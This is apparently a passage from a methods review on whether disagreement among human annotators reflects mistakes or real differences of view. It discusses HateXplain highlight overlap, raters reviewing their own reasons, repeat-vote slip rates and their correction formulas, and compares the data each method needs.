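Raters' reasons are a second kind of evidence. In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters also highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these highlights to test whether disagreements come from careless reading.

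Raters disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 test posts. On 405 of those, or 42.6%, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". For these 405 posts, the researchers measured how much each pair of raters' highlights overlapped by dividing the number of words both raters highlighted by the number either highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

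The overlap in highlighted words is good evidence that raters weren't clicking without reading, since people who did that would be unlikely to highlight the same words as everyone else. Other mistakes wouldn't change which words a rater highlights. If a post quotes a slur to condemn it, a rater who misses the quotation marks will highlight the same slur as a rater who notices them. So will someone who misunderstands the definition of hate speech or picks the wrong label by accident. Many hateful posts also contain an obvious word to highlight, which would produce a high overlap whatever the raters were thinking. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters, a 2–1 split could still mean that one person misread the post.

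They also trained three classifiers: one on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. They report that about 70% of predictions on disputed posts sided with the majority. The classifiers' accuracy on those posts, measured against the majority label, was only 55% to 58%, so the 70% probably includes predictions that matched none of the raters. The result shows that dissenters have little influence on the classifiers. It doesn't show that they were right to dissent, because models would tend to side with the majority whether the third vote was a slip or a sincere opinion.

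### Asking raters to review their own reasons

A more direct test is to ask the dissenters. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four trained raters label 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the dataset Kohli used, and write a reason for each label. Raters could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

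Annotators stood by 88.6% of the reasons they gave for their own labels. A label counted as an error if none of the people who gave it upheld their reason. Removing those errors reduced the average number of different labels per sentence pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained.

The researchers then ranked the 878 labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 42 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. For most of these low-support labels, though, someone who had given the label still defended it a month later. Rankings based on the raters' reasons did only slightly better than counting votes. Ranking labels by how many "yes" judgments their reasons got from the other raters found 47 errors, and ranking them by scores from the language model GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46.

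These raters could change their minds after seeing someone else's argument, so the 11.4% of reasons they abandoned includes some they were persuaded to drop as well as some that were mistakes. Some of the remaining variation came from lasting habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that one of the four raters chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. The review also takes a long time, about 26 hours per person for the labels and reasons and another 15 for the second round. And while people can give better or worse arguments about whether one sentence implies another, a preference for a shorter poem may have no reason that anyone could check.

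### Asking the same rater twice

Asking a rater to vote again on the same comparison requires no written reasons. Unlike a single vote, it also separates the rater's settled opinion about that comparison from what Chew and colleagues call situational noise, such as fatigue or distraction.

Let S be the rate at which raters agree with their own earlier votes, while A is still the agreement rate between different raters. If the second vote is independent of the first apart from the rater's underlying preference, the share of disagreement between people that comes from individual instability is

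(1 − S) / (1 − A).

At A = 0.75 and S = 0.85, this is 0.15/0.25, or 60%. The other 40% comes from lasting differences between raters. Raters who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, which makes S too high and the instability look too small.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the best available figure for how often raters of chatbot responses agree with themselves, 68.0%. Even when raters had first called one response much better, they chose it again in only 34 of 46 cases. A slip rate of 20% on every vote would produce 68% self-agreement. But raters could also answer "about the same", and the study seems to count a tie on the second occasion as a change. If ties were as common in the repeats as in the main dataset, where they made up 18% of judgments, raters reversed their choice only about 14% of the time. A slip rate of 9% would explain that. The sample is too small to make either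 slip rate precise.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that raters were more consistent with themselves. They scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then scored some of them again after a long delay with the order reversed. The scores moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. The ratings appear to measure how alike two responses are, which is probably easier to judge consistently than which is better.

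A changed vote is not necessarily a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference that is reasonable to train on. They distinguish this from having no opinion and answering only because they have to. A consistent vote isn't necessarily valid either, because a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive" will give the same wrong answer every time.

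When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in one direction. A developer who drops them may be removing careless raters, a group with weaker opinions, or some of each.

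If a developer does know the slip rate e, it can correct the average vote share:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

If raters slip on 10% of votes, correcting for those slips raises an observed share of 74% to 80%. The correction moves the estimate away from one half, the opposite of shrinkage, because slips pull the votes toward an even split. It applies to averages over many comparisons and can't be used to tell which of three votes was the slip.

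Checking one person takes many repeats. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a rater who judges a fraction η of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance that two votes on the same comparison match is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ allows for careful raters who still change their minds. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches 95% of the time and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons matches 86% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 107 repeated comparisons. Checking votes against an expert's is often harder, because a careful rater may simply disagree with the expert. On three of the four preference datasets that the researchers examined, even an ideal test of this kind would need 100 to 500 comparisons per rater.

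*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests a way to check a rater's consistency without repeating comparisons. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. But someone voting at random breaks this rule in only a quarter of triples, compared with contradicting themselves in half of repeats, so each triple is less informative than a repeat.

### What each method needs

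The table gives rough minimums. The figures for the Dawid–Skene model, clustering and repeat votes come from standard errors, and the others come from the studies.

| Method | Votes per comparison | Votes per rater | Usable with two to five votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 2 or more | Dozens | Yes, but it penalises consistent minorities |
| NUTMEG | 5 for a 30% minority, over 15 for a 10% minority | About 17 in the simulations | Only for large groups that the developer can identify |
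| Agreement-based clustering | 3 to 5 in the tested datasets | About 50 shared with each other rater | Yes, if the pool is small or everyone judges a common set |
| Reviewing reasons | 1, with a reason and a later review | No minimum | Yes, on a sample |
| Repeat votes | 1, and a repeat from the same person | About 100 repeats to judge one rater | Yes |

With two votes per comparison, the Dawid–Skene model also needs groups of three raters in which each pair has judged some of the same comparisons. The three pairwise agreement rates can then determine all three raters' accuracies. Two raters are not enough because they have only one agreement rate between them.

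Repeat votes are the easiest to add to an ordinary preference dataset, because measuring the whole pool takes far fewer repeats per person than judging each rater. A thousand repeats spread over many raters would measure S to within about two percentage points. A developer also needs about a thousand second votes from different people to estimate the prior strength. With both sets of votes, the developer could estimate roughly how much of the disagreement is instability and how much is lasting difference. To find out which explains a particular 2–1 vote, the developer would have to go back to the dissenter.
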